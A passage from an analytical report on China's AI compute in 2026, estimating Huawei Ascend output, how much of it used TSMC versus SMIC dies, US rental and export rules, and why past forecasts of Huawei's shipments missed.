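| Licensed H200s | 480,000 | up to about 100,000, with 600,000 more in Hong Kong |
| Huawei Ascends | 200,000 | 880,000 |
| Smuggled chips, and Ascends illegally made abroad | 120,000 | 312,000–480,000 if smuggling kept its 2025 pace |
| Total | 800,000 | 1.3–1.5 million, without the chips in Hong Kong |

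The Huawei figure in the last column is Epoch AI's median forecast for the year, and delays in Chinese HBM could lower it. It is more than four times Grunewald's figure. The conversion may explain part of the gap, because comparing chips at the B300's faster 4-bit speed would raise all of Grunewald's figures by about a third. Grunewald also expected an HBM shortage to hold Huawei back, while Epoch AI assumes that half of the year's Ascends are 950PRs, which don't use HBM.

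No one has published an estimate of smuggling in 2026, so the range in the table repeats ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's figures for 2025. The real number could be lower, since American investigators disrupted several large operations. It could also be higher, because Beijing's limits on H200s left Chinese companies short of powerful chips, and smuggled Blackwells are faster than H200s.

On these figures, Huawei supplied 60% to 68% of the compute China added during the year. This excludes other Chinese designers, for which there is no comparable forecast. If SMIC made all the Ascend 950 dies and TSMC made all the 910C dies, Chinese foundries made 37% to 42% of the added compute. If Beijing had allowed the 600,000 H200s into China, Huawei's share would have been 43% to 47%, with the same output from Chinese factories.

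If smuggling continues at its 2025 pace of 312,000, adding the year's new chips to ChinaTalk's count brings the compute inside China to about 3.1 million H100e at the end of 2026. The designer-based share rises from 50% to 57%. The foundry-based share rises more, from 11% to 24% if TSMC made every 910B and 910C die, and from 30% to 41% if SMIC made half of them. The 24% is slightly too low, because even a stockpile of 2.9 million dies could not have covered all the 910Cs in Epoch AI's forecast. The increase in the foundry-based share depends heavily on SMIC making the 950's dies.

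China adds little compute by world standards. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million H100e in 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the compute sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

### New limits on renting abroad

Until November 2026 a Chinese company could usually rent chips abroad that it couldn't legally import. Grunewald left these rentals out of the forecast because the user doesn't own the chips. But Grunewald noted an estimate that the largest cluster shared by ByteDance and Oracle might reach 250,000 B300-equivalents by the summer. That is about 625,000 H100e, nearly as much as all the known rentals in King's count.

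The US rule that tightened the foundry controls on 19 November also targets this route. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China.

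The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed in TFLOP/s by the number of bits in each value. For an H100 that is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, so:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100e

About 300 B200s are enough to reach the limit. Tencent's deal in Japan is around 50 times the limit. Morrison Foerster notes that operators can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between data centres that they run as a single system.

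Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". The roughly one million H100e in ChinaTalk's estimate could therefore still be in use in early December 2026, although much of it is now at risk. The Carnegie Endowment reports that many of the contracts in Southeast Asia run for five to seven years. This gives cloud companies a strong reason to apply for licences.

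If every rental ended, Chinese companies would lose 36% of the compute in ChinaTalk's total. The designer-based share of the remaining compute would rise from 32% to 50%, and the foundry-based share in the half-SMIC case would rise from 19% to 30%, even though China would have made no more chips. The actual loss should be smaller, since BIS can grant licences and the rule doesn't cover customers who rent less than the threshold.

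## Separating design ability from manufacturing ability

The speed of Huawei's Ascend 910C depends partly on its design and partly on the process TSMC or SMIC used to make it, so speed alone doesn't show how good China's foundries are. To separate the two factors, analysts compare chips from different designers made at the same foundry, or chips from the same designer made on different processes.

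### Area, density and arithmetic per transistor

Peak speed is the product of three quantities:

peak speed = logic area × transistors per mm² × operations per second per transistor

The designer largely decides the chip's area, though the foundry's yield limits how large a chip is affordable. Density depends mainly on the foundry. Operations per transistor depend on the chip's architecture, including how many of its transistors do arithmetic, and on its clock speed (the number of cycles it completes per second).

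Nvidia's A100 (2020) and H100 (2022) are a good example. TSMC made the A100 on its 7 nm process, N7, and the H100 on a newer process in its 5 nm family. Nvidia lists the A100 at 54.2 billion transistors on 826 mm², while the H100 has 80 billion on 814 mm².

| | A100 | H100 | H100 ÷ A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic area | 826 mm² | 814 mm² | 0.99 |
| Transistors per mm² | 65.6 million | 98.3 million | 1.50 |
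| Operations per second per transistor (16-bit) | 5,760 | 12,360 | 2.15 |
| Peak speed (16-bit) | 312 TFLOP/s | 989 TFLOP/s | 3.17 |

Because the three ratios multiply, their logarithms add, so density accounts for ln 1.50 ÷ ln 3.17 = 35% of the gain. Architecture and clock speed account for the rest, some of which is also due to TSMC, since a better process lets transistors switch faster on the same power.

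### Nvidia and Huawei on TSMC's 7 nm

An A100 and a 910C with TSMC dies share a foundry and a class of process, so most of the difference between them comes from design.

| Chip | Process | Logic area | 16-bit peak | Peak per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | TSMC, 7 nm class | 826 mm² | 312 TFLOP/s | 0.38 |
| 910C with TSMC dies | TSMC, 7 nm class | 1,331 mm² | 752–800 TFLOP/s | 0.56–0.60 |
| H100 | TSMC, 5 nm family | 814 mm² | 989 TFLOP/s | 1.21 |

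A table like this can easily include the wrong speed. *The A100 Datacenter GPU and Ampere Architecture* gives 624 TFLOP/s, the doubled speed for calculations with many zeros. Using that figure would give the A100 0.76 TFLOP/s per mm² and rank it above the 910C.

Huawei's speed is less certain, but it can be rebuilt from the chip's parts. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* describes 24 matrix cores on each of the 910C's two dies. CSET worked out that a core in the closely related 910B does 8,704 operations per cycle, and it gives 1.8 GHz as the clock speed of one 910B model. If the 910C is the same:

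48 × 8,704 × 1.8 billion = 752 TFLOP/s

That is half the 8-bit peak of about 1,500 implied by Huawei's own test results, as expected. The more common figures of 780 and 800 would need a clock of about 1.9 GHz.

The figures for the two companies' chips also cover different parts of the chip. In slides from 2019, Liao, a Huawei chip architect, describes a core whose matrix unit does 4,096 multiply-and-add steps per cycle, or 8,192 operations. The other 512 operations in CSET's figure must come from the core's vector units, which handle simpler calculations. Nvidia's 312 TFLOP/s covers only matrix units. Without the vector units, the 910C's figure drops to 708 TFLOP/s at 1.8 GHz, or 0.53 TFLOP/s per mm².

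On TSMC's 7 nm process, Huawei's 910C therefore fits 41% to 59% more peak AI arithmetic into each square millimetre than Nvidia's A100 did in 2020.

The H100 delivers about twice the performance per mm² of the 910C. BestHub's *What Lies Behind Huawei’s Ascend 910C AI Chip?* cites a similar comparison by Lennart Heim, in which the 910C has about 80% of the H100's performance with about 60% more logic area. BestHub attributes the difference to Huawei's less efficient architecture, but much of it could come from the newer TSMC process used for the H100. If the 910C were as dense as the A100, the H100's higher density would explain a factor of 1.5, leaving a factor of about 1.4 for Nvidia's architecture and clock speed.

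The 910C's transistor density is unclear. Lockwood, who keeps public notes on AI hardware, lists about 53 billion transistors for the chip. If that count covers both dies, the density is 40 million per mm², which looks too low beside the A100's 66 million. Huawei's design would then do 2.6 times as many operations per transistor as the A100. If the count covers only one die, the density is 80 million per mm² and the ratio is 1.3.

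### Why peak speed flatters the Ascend

Huawei's matrix unit explains much of its lead over the A100. A unit that multiplies two 16 × 16 matrices takes in 512 numbers and does 4,096 multiplications, so it does a lot of arithmetic with little data movement. Liao's slides compare Huawei's core with a GPU core, scaling both areas to a 12 nm process. Huawei's core delivers 8 trillion 16-bit operations per second in 13.2 mm², and the GPU core delivers 1.7 trillion in 5.2 mm², so Huawei's delivers 1.9 times as many operations per second per mm².

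Nvidia used some of the A100's area for other work. The chip can do 19.5 TFLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need, and customers can split it into as many as seven separate processors. The first Ascend 910 couldn't multiply matrices directly even in 32-bit arithmetic. *SGEMM-cube* (2025) describes a workaround that uses three 16-bit multiplications for each 32-bit one, which cuts the chip's peak from 256 TFLOP/s to 85. Someone buying chips for climate models would rank the two designs very differently from someone running chatbots.

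Designers can also raise the peak by adding arithmetic units that the memory can't keep supplied. Dividing peak speed by memory bandwidth gives the number of operations a chip must do on each byte it fetches to stay fully busy. *SGEMM-cube* puts this at 153 for an A100 and 295 for an H100. For the 910C, it is 780 ÷ 3.2 = 244, so its peak is harder to reach than the A100's but easier than the H100's.

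Moving circuits off the logic die has a similar effect on the figures. The fastest version of the first 910 reached 320 ÷ 456 = 0.70 TFLOP/s per mm², partly because its input and output circuits were on a separate die. The 910C has no such die, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. Huawei also gave the newer logic die a much larger cache, which helps a chip get closer to its peak speed in real work, but peak speed per mm² fell.

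Tests suggest that Huawei's peak figures are a fair guide to real performance. The first 910 had about 82% of the A100's peak speed, and TechInsights reported that it got about 90% of the A100's score when 512 chips of each type trained an image-recognition model. In Huawei's own tests on one demanding part of a language model, a 910C die reached 65.4% of its peak speed and Nvidia's H800 reached 66.7% of its own.

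Results for a whole language model vary more. XPU.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910* cites since-deleted DeepSeek reports that put the 910C at 60% of an H100's speed. Huawei's results for running a DeepSeek model imply about 90% of an H100's speed. The ratio of the chips' peak speeds, 76% to 81%, falls between the two.

### Judging SMIC by its phone chips

The 910C comparison reflects Huawei's design and TSMC's manufacturing. To judge SMIC, analysts need chips that SMIC definitely made, and the best-studied ones are Huawei's Kirin phone processors. The Kirin 9020 and 9030 come close to a controlled experiment, because Huawei designed both and SMIC made the 9020 on its N+2 process and the 9030 on the next one, N+3.

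Ahmad and Wagner found that the mid-sized processor core hardly changed in design between the two chips but shrank by about 22%. The new process alone should account for most of that, because it reduced both the gate pitch and the cell height:

(57 ÷ 63) × (228 ÷ 252) = 0.82

That is an 18% reduction in area. The rest came from better layout and other process changes. SMIC's memory cells shrank by about 19%, though Ahmad and Wagner note that the N+2 cells were unusually large to begin with.

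SMIC's N+3 process has a density of 113 million transistors per mm², about level with TSMC's N6 and half that of N3P. This figure comes from a standard formula that gives 60% of the weight to a simple logic gate and 40% to a flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit. It describes tightly packed logic, while the A100's 66 million is an average over the whole chip. Comparing the two figures would wrongly suggest that SMIC had far surpassed TSMC's 7 nm.

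Huawei uses yet another method to count transistor density. Epoch AI reports that Huawei gives 155 million transistors per mm² for its 2025 Kirin, the chip whose process Ahmad and Wagner put at 113 million. For its 2026 Kirin, Huawei gives 238 million, more than N3P's 224 million. Most of that increase comes from stacking part of the logic in two layers and dividing the transistor count by the area of one layer. Stacking is an advance in design and packaging, but it doesn't make SMIC's transistors smaller.

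Density is also a poor guide to speed or power. Ahmad and Wagner compared the Kirin 9030's fastest core with the main core of Apple's M1, a 2020 chip that TSMC made on a 5 nm process. At similar power, Apple's core was 57% faster overall and did 35% more work per clock cycle. The rest of its lead came from a clock speed about 16% higher (1.57 ÷ 1.35 = 1.16). Work per cycle depends mostly on design, while clock speed at a given power depends heavily on the process. Apple's newer M5 does 1.6 times as much work per cycle as the Kirin and runs at about 1.7 times its clock speed. Huawei is behind both Apple chips on both measures, and the clock-speed gap is much larger with the M5 than with the M1.

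Yield also depends on both design and manufacturing ability. Huawei's switch to a smaller die roughly doubles the expected yield even if SMIC's defect density stays the same. Defect density is a fairer measure of a foundry, but the estimates for SMIC are too imprecise to show how far it is behind TSMC. Cost is no easier to measure, although SMIC's N+3 wafers should be more expensive than TSMC's N6 wafers if equipment prices are similar, because N+3 needs an extra round of pattern doubling. SMIC's production volume is also uncertain by a factor of three.

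The Kirin evidence therefore shows that SMIC's process improved measurably between N+2 and N+3, but not that SMIC can make large AI dies cheaply.

### CSET's comparison of the 910 and 910B

CSET's 2024 study assumed that SMIC made the 910B and used the chip to judge both companies, Huawei and SMIC. The discovery of TSMC dies in the chip affects the judgement of each company differently.

The conclusions about design hold up best, because CSET drew them from Huawei's technical documents and they don't depend on who made the chip. CSET found that peak speed rose from 320 to 400 TFLOP/s. It attributed 60 of the extra 80 to better hardware (40 to a faster clock and 20 to a second vector unit in each core) and the other 20 to Huawei's decision to start counting vector units.

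But the split is doubtful. If the fastest first-generation chip had 32 active cores, each doing 8,192 operations per cycle, it ran at 1.22 GHz. By CSET's formula, a 910B with 25 cores needs 1.84 GHz to reach 400 TFLOP/s. The clock speed rose by half while the core count fell by 22%. The vector units add only about 24 TFLOP/s in total, not 40, so the real hardware gain was probably closer to 70 than 60.

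CSET's inferences about SMIC fare worse. It offered two likely reasons for the 910B's lower core count:

- The die still had 32 cores, but SMIC's poor yields meant that only 20 to 25 of them worked.
- Huawei designed a smaller die with fewer cores, to get more chips from SMIC's limited supply of wafers. In CSET's example, a 26-core die would measure 422 mm² and fit 131 to a wafer.

The die photographs in Tom's Hardware contradict both, since they show only 25 cores on a die much larger than the first 910's. The better explanation, which CSET mentioned in a note, is that removing cores made room for a larger cache, a trade that a designer might make at any foundry.

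Huawei's documents changed the 910C's core count from 50 to 24, which CSET also read as a possible sign of manufacturing trouble. But the 910C that Huawei later described has 24 cores on each of two dies, or 48 in total. Huawei therefore did roughly double the 910B's core count, whatever the 24 in the documents meant.

CSET's description of the 910B as "a true Chinese-made alternative" to the A100 now applies only to the unknown share of 910Bs with SMIC dies. CSET may still have been right that SMIC's yields were low, since later estimates also suggest this, but the 910B's core count was poor evidence for it.

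The same mistake is easy to make with the Ascend 950. According to Lockwood, its full design has 36 matrix cores, but Huawei sells the 950PR with 32 or 28 and the 950DT with 36, 32 or 28. Huawei's specifications imply 486 TFLOP/s per chip in 16-bit arithmetic for its Atlas 950 system, which matches the 32-core version, and 425 TFLOP/s for a smaller server, which matches the 28-core version.

The slower versions may well be dies with faulty cores, which would reflect SMIC's yields. But Huawei sold the first 910, made at TSMC, with as few as 30 of its 32 cores active, and companies also disable working cores to offer a cheaper model. Without knowing how many chips of each version Huawei sells, nobody can calculate a yield from the core counts.

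They do affect estimates of compute. The 28-core 950PR reaches 804 TFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, or 0.41 H100e, compared with the 0.51 that Epoch AI's figures imply. If all 750,000 950PRs in Epoch AI's forecast were this version, they would provide about 305,000 H100e instead of 379,000.

### Large systems and software

Huawei can also make up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Patel and colleagues compare its CloudMatrix 384, which has 384 of the 910C, with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which has 72 Blackwell chips. Huawei's system has 300,000 TFLOP/s of 16-bit compute and Nvidia's has 180,000:

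(384 ÷ 72) × (780 ÷ 2,500) = 5.33 × 0.31 = 1.7

Huawei's system is 1.7 times as fast because it has more than five times as many chips. It also uses 4.1 times the power.

Making that many chips work together takes skill. Nvidia announced a 256-chip system in 2022 but never produced it, because the optical links and extra network layer made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Huawei's system uses 6,912 optical transceivers. In one of Huawei's tests, processors combined results from 256 others in 149 microseconds on its system and 360 on a cluster of Nvidia H800s.

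None of this is evidence about SMIC, because the system would perform the same with dies from either foundry that met the same specification. Huawei's approach makes it more dependent on foundries. Its 384 chips contain about 511,000 mm² of logic silicon, while Nvidia's 72 contain at most about 122,000 mm², since each has two dies of no more than 850 mm². Huawei therefore uses at least four times as much working silicon to get 1.7 times the compute.

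Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950, will be harder to judge. Huawei has announced a version with 8,192 chips, although its product page lists only versions with 64 or 1,024. Epoch AI explains that at 8,192 chips, Huawei can't give every chip a full-speed path to every other, so performance will depend on how well software keeps heavy traffic between neighbouring chips. Huawei hasn't published the network measurements that outsiders would need to test this.

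Software can change benchmark results more than a generation of manufacturing does. Epoch AI cites a test in which the same Nvidia system produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another. In Huawei's tests, overlapping two batches of work raised prompt-reading speed by 23% to 31% on unchanged chips. An Ascend chip may therefore score higher in this year's benchmark than in last year's because of software alone.

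Huawei's best-known benchmark result, 6,688 tokens per second for each 910C, is a projection that assumes a perfectly even workload. The measured figure was 5,655, or 3.76 tokens per second for each TFLOP/s. That is higher than the standard H100 result of 3.18 but lower than the 3.96 that DeepSeek achieved on H800s. Huawei had a reason to emphasise the projection, because its paper was meant "to build confidence" in Chinese chips, according to a Huawei scientist quoted by Tom's Hardware.

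### When design and process develop together

Design ability and manufacturing ability may be impossible to separate completely, because foundries and designers adjust a process and its circuits to suit each other, a practice known as design-technology co-optimisation. SMIC's N+3 process gets part of its density this way. It has the same gate pitch as TSMC's N6, but it puts a gate's electrical contact directly above the active part of the transistor, which saves space that N6 uses. This arrangement requires cells designed to work with it and software that can lay them out.

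The manufacturing process also limits what the designer can do. TSMC offers N6 customers a compact set of circuit blocks and a larger, faster set, which designers can use where timing is critical. Ahmad and Wagner found only the compact type in the Kirin 9030, so a circuit in that chip may be slow because Huawei had no faster blocks to use. Nvidia's architecture also benefits from its foundry, since a denser process leaves room for larger caches and wider arithmetic units.

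No formula can assign every transistor's performance to one company, as the objection says, but the overlap between design and manufacturing varies in size, and we can sometimes put an upper limit on it. In the Kirin's mid-sized core, the smaller pitches explain at least 80% of the shrink on a logarithmic scale, so layout explains at most a fifth, and SMIC's process clearly improved. The overlap is much larger in the M1 comparison, where attributing exactly 35% of the gap to Huawei's design would be false precision.

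A rough separation is also enough for most policy questions. If Huawei lost access to TSMC's dies, its engineers would keep their knowledge of matrix units, networks and software, but they would have to apply it to whatever SMIC could make. The A100 comparison suggests that Huawei's designs would not be the main obstacle, at least for 7 nm-class chips.

The cleanest test would compare two 910Cs, one with TSMC dies and one with SMIC dies. Huawei sells both under the same name, so both should reach the same advertised speed, but the SMIC version might need more power, or more of SMIC's dies might be rejected. A laboratory could measure the power with a few chips of each kind, but it would first have to find a 910C with SMIC dies. Patel and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that every 910B and 910C that the US government, TechInsights and others had acquired contained TSMC dies.

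## Judging progress from shipment figures

Arguments about export controls often start from the number of Ascends that Huawei ships in a year. That number depends both on how many dies Chinese factories make and on how many TSMC dies Huawei takes out of storage:

chips shipped = chips with Chinese-made logic + chips with stockpiled logic

While the stockpile lasts, shipments exceed what Chinese factories have supplied. As it runs down, the second term shrinks and offsets growth in the first. Suppose a company has enough foreign dies for 120,000 chips and a domestic supplier that is expanding fast:

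| Year | Chips with stockpiled dies | Chips with domestic dies | Chips shipped | Growth in shipments | Growth in domestic output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 60,000 | | |
| 2 | 50,000 | 30,000 | 80,000 | 33% | 200% |
| 3 | 20,000 | 60,000 | 80,000 | none | 100% |
| 4 | none | 100,000 | 100,000 | 25% | 67% |

Treating the 60,000 chips shipped in year 1 as domestic production would overstate it sixfold. Shipments are flat in year 3, which would suggest that domestic production had stalled, although it had doubled. By year 4 the stockpile is gone and shipments equal domestic production. But shipments have grown by only 67% since year 1, while domestic production has risen tenfold.

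### From 2025 to 2026

For 2025, Patel and colleagues count 805,000 Ascends, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Treating the rest as 910Bs at their lower rating gives:

(653,000 × 0.79) + (152,000 × 0.28) ≈ 560,000 H100e

Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. The number of chips rises by 86% but compute by only 57%, because Huawei's 950 has a lower rated speed than its 910C. Huawei's revenue gives a rough check on these growth rates. Wu reported in the Financial Times that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to grow 60%, from $7.5 billion to about $12 billion.

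These growth rates all describe Huawei's sales, whoever made the dies. If SMIC made the logic for all of the 950s and TSMC made it for all of the 910Cs, chips with Chinese-made logic provide about 540,000 H100e in 2026. How much that has grown depends on SMIC's unknown share of the 2025 total:

| SMIC's share of 2025 Ascend compute | Chinese-made logic in 2025, H100e | Chinese-made logic, 2026 ÷ 2025 | Foreign-made logic, 2026 ÷ 2025 |
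|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56,000 | 9.6 | 0.7 |
| 25% | 140,000 | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 280,000 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 75% | 420,000 | 1.3 | 2.4 |

Chinese-made logic grew faster than total compute if SMIC's share was lower in 2025 than in 2026, when it was 61%. The first two rows look more likely than the last, since a stockpile of 2.9 million dies could have supplied every Ascend shipped in 2024 and 2025. In the first two rows, total compute rises by 57% even though the foreign-made part shrinks.

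The total of 540,000 H100e is uncertain because about 70% of it comes from 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, which two insiders described as Huawei's plan for the year, according to RTHK (2026). They expected mass production to begin in April and full shipments in the second half. If Huawei finishes only 500,000 by the end of December, the total falls to about 414,000 H100e. Epoch AI notes that its figure of 1.5 million chips agrees with a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expected to ship, but both numbers may reflect the same company plan. Any 910Cs with SMIC dies would raise the total.

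Shipments also don't show how many dies SMIC made in 2025 that Huawei lacked the memory to use. Suppose SMIC made 1 million dies that year and Huawei used 200,000. At an 80% packaging yield, those 200,000 would have become finished chips equal to 63,000 H100e, while all 1 million could have provided 316,000. If SMIC then made only Ascend 950 dies in 2026, its output in H100e would have grown 1.7-fold, but shipments of chips with its dies would have grown 8.6-fold. Unsold finished chips distort the comparison less, at least in 2026, because the 910C had sold out in China by August (Liang, 2026, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*).

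### Forecasts that missed

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, estimated that China could make about 200,000 advanced chips. TrendForce's summary lists AI training and smartphones as uses for such chips, but the estimate can't have included phone processors, because Huawei ships those by the tens of millions. A week later a congressman asked Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, what the number covered. Kessler replied that Huawei's Ascend "production capacity" for 2025 would be "at or below 200,000", as quoted in Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reports that Kessler also warned against a false sense of security, saying China was catching up quickly.

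Huawei doesn't publish its shipments, but Epoch AI and Patel and colleagues both estimate that it shipped about 800,000 chips in 2025, four times the official ceiling. Huawei's stockpile of TSMC dies is the most likely reason the ceiling was too low. Even 2 million dies, the lower of the published counts, were enough for 800,000 910Cs at two dies per chip and an 80% packaging yield, although Huawei had used some of them in 2024.

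Kessler may have meant only what Chinese factories could make. If so, the estimate of 200,000 910Cs (158,000 H100e, or 28% of the 2025 total) could have been about right for SMIC but far too low for Huawei. But Kessler added that most or all of the chips would go to companies in China, which sounds like a forecast of finished chips. Patel and colleagues thought 200,000 was far too low for SMIC as well.

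Other low estimates also gave the stockpile too little weight. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cited a reported Huawei target of 400,000 Ascends for 2025 and mentioned in a footnote that TSMC had made over 2 million dies for Huawei. In December 2025, CFR used 400,000 as its median and called 800,000 "double the highest public estimates", although Patel and colleagues had published an estimate of 805,000 three months earlier. CFR credited SemiAnalysis with a forecast of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, which is close to the number Patel and colleagues expected Chinese memory to support in 2026.

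For 2026, Patel and colleagues expected output to fall to about 300,000, assuming that HBM smuggling stopped. They were close to Epoch AI on the part they modelled, since Epoch AI thinks Chinese HBM can support 240,000 950DTs. The remaining 1.26 million chips in Epoch AI's estimate depend on other memory:

- 950PRs, with the cheaper memory that Patel and colleagues had dismissed, account for 60% of the difference. Ten days after their article, Huawei published a roadmap that included the 950PR.
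- 910Cs account for 34%, because Epoch AI thinks more foreign HBM was left for 2026 than Patel and colleagues did.
- 950DTs with newly smuggled HBM account for the other 6%.

US officials then made the opposite mistake. By December 2025 they had concluded that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI expects 430,000. An estimate can reach the millions by counting logic capacity and ignoring memory, as Patel and colleagues did to get their hypothetical 5 million.

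Confusing dies with chips can also produce a wrong trend. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* carried a Bloomberg report from September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in all. The second figure is close to Epoch AI's 1.5 million, but Epoch AI's figure counts chips, which contain 3 million dies. If every chip has two dies, Huawei planned no more than 800,000 chips for 2026, about the same as in 2025.

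The table compares these forecasts with later estimates. The later estimates for 2026 are still forecasts, because the year isn't over.

| Forecaster | Date | Year forecast | Forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | June 2025 | 2025 | at most 200,000 Ascends | about 800,000 |
| CFR, median and high cases | December 2025 | 2025 | 400,000 and 800,000 | about 800,000 |
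| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 2026 | about 300,000 | 1.5 million |
| Huawei's reported plan | September 2025 | 2026 | up to 1.6 million dies | 3 million dies |
| White House officials | December 2025 | 2026 | "a few million" 910Cs | 430,000 910Cs |
| CFR, median and high cases | December 2025 | 2026 | 1 million and 2 million | 1.5 million |

### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

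Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, about four times as many as Huawei. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, and their combined computing power equals that of 23 million H100s (23 million H100e). The next table shows Huawei's output as a percentage of that total under different definitions of what counts as Huawei's output.

| Huawei's 2026 output | H100e | Compared with Nvidia's |
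|---|---|---|
| All Ascends | 880,000 | 3.8% |
| Ascend 950s only, assuming SMIC made their logic | 540,000 | 2.3% |
| Ascend 950s without smuggled memory | 500,000 | 2.2% |
| Ascend 950DTs with Chinese HBM | 121,000 | 0.5% |

The share in the first row reaches only 6% even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals. CFR gets a similar 4% for 2026 in its high case, down from 5% in 2025, and expects 2% in 2027. The Carnegie Endowment compared all American firms with all Chinese producers and cited estimates that the American firms would make at least 50 times as much compute in 2026.

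Some versions of the comparison overstate the gap. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* puts Huawei below 1% of its American competitors, but counts only 750,000 of Huawei's newest chips. That omits half of the Ascend chips in Epoch AI's forecast and more than half of their total compute.

Huawei would need about 45 million Ascend 950s to match Nvidia's 23 million H100e. An illustrative 35% yield gives 20 finished chips per wafer, so Huawei would need roughly 188,000 wafers a month, three times the highest estimate of SMIC's entire advanced capacity in 2026. It would also need memory for all of those chips.

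The gap looks smaller in memory bandwidth than in compute. Epoch AI calculates that Ascends made with Chinese HBM alone would have 1.4% of the bandwidth of Nvidia's 2026 output and about 0.5% of its compute. It expects those shares to reach 3.2% and about 1% by 2028.

Nvidia's figure of 23 million is also based on who designed the chips, since TSMC makes their logic dies. Comparing it with only the Ascends that have Chinese-made logic dies therefore applies a stricter test to Huawei than to Nvidia. The comparison is still useful for export policy, because Nvidia can keep ordering from TSMC and Huawei legally can't. It doesn't measure how much the United States makes at home.

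Nvidia's total is also a worldwide figure. Eric Xu of Huawei said in September 2026 that Ascends now outsell Nvidia's chips in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). That is plausible even if Huawei makes less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia, because Beijing blocked most of the H200s that Nvidia sold for China from entering the mainland. Xu's comparison, like other market-share figures, is by brand.

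### Whether the controls have failed

Nvidia has argued most prominently that China is close to catching up. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that "China is right behind us", a remark that Blablová and Rahman set out to answer. He later called China "nanoseconds behind", a claim that ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* disputes in an interview with Chris McGuire, a former US official. Nvidia has a large commercial interest in the question. Huang values the Chinese market at $50 billion, according to Transport Topics' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*.

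Huang had some evidence on the speed of single chips, but his case is weaker once the foundry that made them is taken into account. Blablová and Rahman found that the gap between the best Chinese and Western chips shrank from about tenfold in 2018 to threefold in 2025. The Chinese chip in that comparison was the 910C, and every sample that laboratories had publicly identified contained TSMC dies. Huawei designed its next chip, the slower 950, mainly for SMIC to make. Epoch AI estimates that the 950 has nearly a seventh of the speed of Nvidia's B300 in 4-bit arithmetic, and expects the gap to reach about 17.5-fold in 2027.

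White House officials relied on both system performance and volume when they approved H200 sales in December 2025. They had found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, according to a press report quoted by the House Select Committee on China. Who made the dies affects how many of these systems Huawei can build, but not that finding. Two million 910Cs would be enough for about 5,200 systems, while the 430,000 in Epoch AI's forecast would be enough for about 1,100. Those 430,000 also depend on a stockpile of foreign HBM that Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026.

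Other critics of the controls point to Nvidia's losses. Tech Policy Press argues that the policy was meant to preserve America's technological lead, and contrasts the results with Nvidia's earlier dominance of China's AI chip market. Counting dies by the foundry that made them doesn't change those lost sales, but it does change what Huawei's 2025 volume shows about Chinese factories. If most of the dies came from TSMC, the volume is evidence that Huawei evaded the controls, but only weak evidence that SMIC had overcome them. Either way, enforcement failed, which is a reason to close the gaps but doesn't prove that controls can't work.

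CFR draws the opposite conclusion from Huawei's output, calling it "evidence that the controls are working". Patel and colleagues agree that controls have held China back, and Epoch AI says they have made it far harder, slower and more expensive for Huawei to compete. The Heritage Foundation's *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake* also rejects the claim that Chinese chips have caught up. Huawei's total output is small whichever foundry made the dies, which supports their view.

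CFR's description of China's compute production as growing at a linear rate fits Huawei's total output better than SMIC's part of it. If SMIC made few or none of the 910B and 910C dies, as CFR suggests, but did make the 950's, then Chinese-made Ascend logic went from almost nothing in 2025 to about 540,000 H100e in 2026. The more of Huawei's earlier dies TSMC made, the faster SMIC's output must have grown under the export controls.

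### Whether the controls speed up Chinese production

A different objection to chip controls is that they give China a reason to build what it can no longer buy. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) makes this argument, as does ITIF (2025), a Washington technology policy think tank. The rise in Chinese-made logic chips is the best output figure for this argument, but counting chips by designer hides much of that rise.

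A rise in Chinese chip production after the export controls doesn't show that the controls caused it. When TSMC stopped supplying Huawei's intermediary, any order that moved to SMIC increased Chinese production even if Huawei's total chip supply stayed the same. To show that the controls sped up China's progress, critics would need to compare SMIC's growth with what it would have been if Huawei had kept its access to TSMC and SMIC had kept its access to better machines.

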